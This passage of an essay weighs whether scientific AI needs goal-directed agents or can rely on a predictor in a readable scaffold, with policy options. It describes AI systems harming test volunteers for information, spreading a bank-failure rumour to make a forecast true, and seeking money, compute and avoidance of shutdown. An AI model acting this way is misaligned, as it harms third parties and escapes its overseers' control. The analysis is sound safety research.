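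Selection is the difficult part. The rules of chess determine who has won, and software can check a formal proof, but in most subjects the AIs would have to judge for themselves, and their errors would accumulate. If 1 per cent of accepted ideas are wrong and a new theory depends on 100 of them, there is only a 37 per cent chance that all 100 are right. Byrnes claims that for selection to keep working inside the box, it must be based on wanting certain results.

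This last step seems too quick. A Bayesian reasoner also selects ideas, but for accuracy rather than for their effects on the world. Byrnes says that people judge ideas by new evidence and by whether the ideas fit together, and a system could do both without wanting anything to happen outside its calculation. His claim is more convincing for inventions and businesses, which somebody has to select by their results. Outside the box, people can do that, so the box tests whether AI could replace a civilisation, which is much more than helping one do research.

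A commenter objected that a perfect imitator of people would also imitate the way they invent things, and might keep their social instincts while doing so. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a subject, but not the learning in between. His claim is about the models he knows and might not hold for better ones.

There is already evidence against a strict version of the necessity claim. In a 2026 essay in *Daedalus*, the physicist Mario Krenn describes programs that designed physics experiments no human physicist could find, including extremely sensitive gravitational-wave detectors. Laboratories have carried out many of the experiments. The programs search for designs that solve a stated problem, which is a kind of optimisation, but they don't need to act in the world to do this.

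*Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) points out that nearly all such successes involve problems that experts had already specified. It calls solving such problems the easy part of science and coming up with them the hard part, which it judged to be beyond the algorithms of the time. That may no longer be true. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025) argues that discovering new laws and mechanisms now depends less on larger models than on closing several gaps, including the one between models and experiments. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025), Krenn hopes to combine his simulators with language models that propose ideas and ways to test them, and perhaps with robots that run the experiments. These are good reasons to connect a predictor to a laboratory, but they don't show that the predictor would need goals.

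Forecasting may suit a predictor even better than designing experiments, because developers can score its forecasts of past events without rewarding it for anything the forecasts cause. A useful test would compare a base model with a version given outcome-based training, using questions about events after both models' training data ended.

### Choosing experiments without goals

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive AI would have to run experiments and gather information. They would leave decisions about both to the scaffold or to people. The scaffold may use a tool only to reduce the error on the current question, and the predictor receives the result only as information to take into account. Software must contextualize any new document before the predictor receives it. The predictor can also learn from records of earlier tool use what a particular search is likely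 to return.

The scaffold still needs a rule for choosing experiments. A common choice is expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the result

Suppose two explanations of a drug's side effect are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty. A test on cells identifies the right explanation 90 per cent of the time, which gains about 0.53 bits. Giving volunteers a high dose always identifies it, which gains one bit. Code that maximises information gain would therefore select the test on volunteers.

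Choosing experiments for their information brings back selection by outcomes. The scaffold picks actions for their expected results, as an agent does, even though the only result it selects for is more information.

A badly written rule could also lead the scaffold to change the thing it is supposed to predict. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail this month, and the code selects the actions that leave the least uncertainty about the answer. Reading the bank's accounts would reduce the uncertainty a little, but spreading a rumour that the bank is insolvent could remove nearly all of it by making failure almost certain. Developers can avoid this by asking about something the action can't change, such as whether the bank would fail if the scaffold did nothing.

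Longer projects are harder to handle. A system that aimed to answer as many questions as possible over many years would benefit from more money, more computers and not being shut down. Limiting the scaffold to the current question removes most of these instrumental goals, but it also excludes a lot of science. Building a telescope, for example, doesn't help with the current question and may take years to help with any other. Either people plan the telescope and the work slows to their pace, which is the drawback Gwern described, or the scaffold plans it and therefore has a long-term goal.

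Being able to read the scaffold's rule still matters, because an auditor could notice that the volunteers' health is missing and add it. But the rule's recommendations become harder to predict as the plans get longer.

Developers may not keep the readable code, either. If Gwern is right, a network trained on the results of its choices would pick better experiments than handwritten code, and competition would push developers to use it. Bengio and colleagues warn that training the predictor itself on the results of its own actions would bring back the selection pressure their design is meant to exclude. They leave the design of a full agent to later work, so we don't yet know how much these restrictions would reduce performance.

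### What companies have chosen

In 2025 and 2026, developers turned increasingly to agents and to reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Goldman (2026) quotes Bengio at Davos in 2025 explaining that agents are "where they can make the fast buck". He called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". He said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI, so even developers who share his worries keep building more powerful systems.

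Users have good reasons to want agents too. Shapira, a career software engineer, said he rarely looks at his code any more. He finds it quicker to describe a change to an agent than to open a file he wrote a year ago and work out what it does.

This is strong evidence that agents are useful and that companies will build them. It is weaker evidence for the necessity claim. Developers combined rewards, tools and more computing power, so we can't tell how well a predictor with the same resources and a good scaffold would have done. If Byrnes is right that coding agents get most of their skill from imitation, and so from prediction, their success also supports Barak's view.

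Byrnes told Shapira he supposed he was surprised by how much language models could do, but he still expects them to struggle more as tasks become less like anything in their data. Good results on very unfamiliar tasks would count against his view of language models, but they would count against the necessity claim only if the model achieved them without outcome-based training, or if researchers could show that this training wasn't responsible.

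### What policy could change

If a predictor can do the work but is slower or more expensive than an agent, policy can change which one companies choose. If it can't do some kinds of work, governments have to either go without that work or accept the risks of agents.

Suppose an agent trained on outcomes saves a company $10 per task compared with a predictor in a readable scaffold. Once in 100,000 tasks, the agent does $2 million of damage to other people, an average of $20 per task. The company will choose the agent if other people bear the cost, but not if the law makes the company pay for the damage. Liability works only if the company can afford to pay, so it would do little to prevent a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or leaves nobody to sue.

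For harms on that scale, governments would have to act in advance. They could require an independent guardrail or a person's approval before an agent takes certain actions, or restrict outcome-based training on long real-world tasks. Approval may achieve little if reviewers accept whatever the system recommends, as Gwern suggests is slowly happening with military drones. Rules in one country could also push the work abroad. Gwern expects markets and armies to penalise anyone who gives up agents, so the rules would probably need to cover the main competitors.

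Governments could also fund research that companies have little commercial reason to pay for. Investors who can already make money from agents may not spend billions of dollars on a full-scale Scientist AI, especially if it might be less capable. With public money, researchers could build increasingly large versions and compare them with agents on the same scientific problems. The results would help show whether companies prefer agents because predictors can't do the work or because agents are cheaper and faster.
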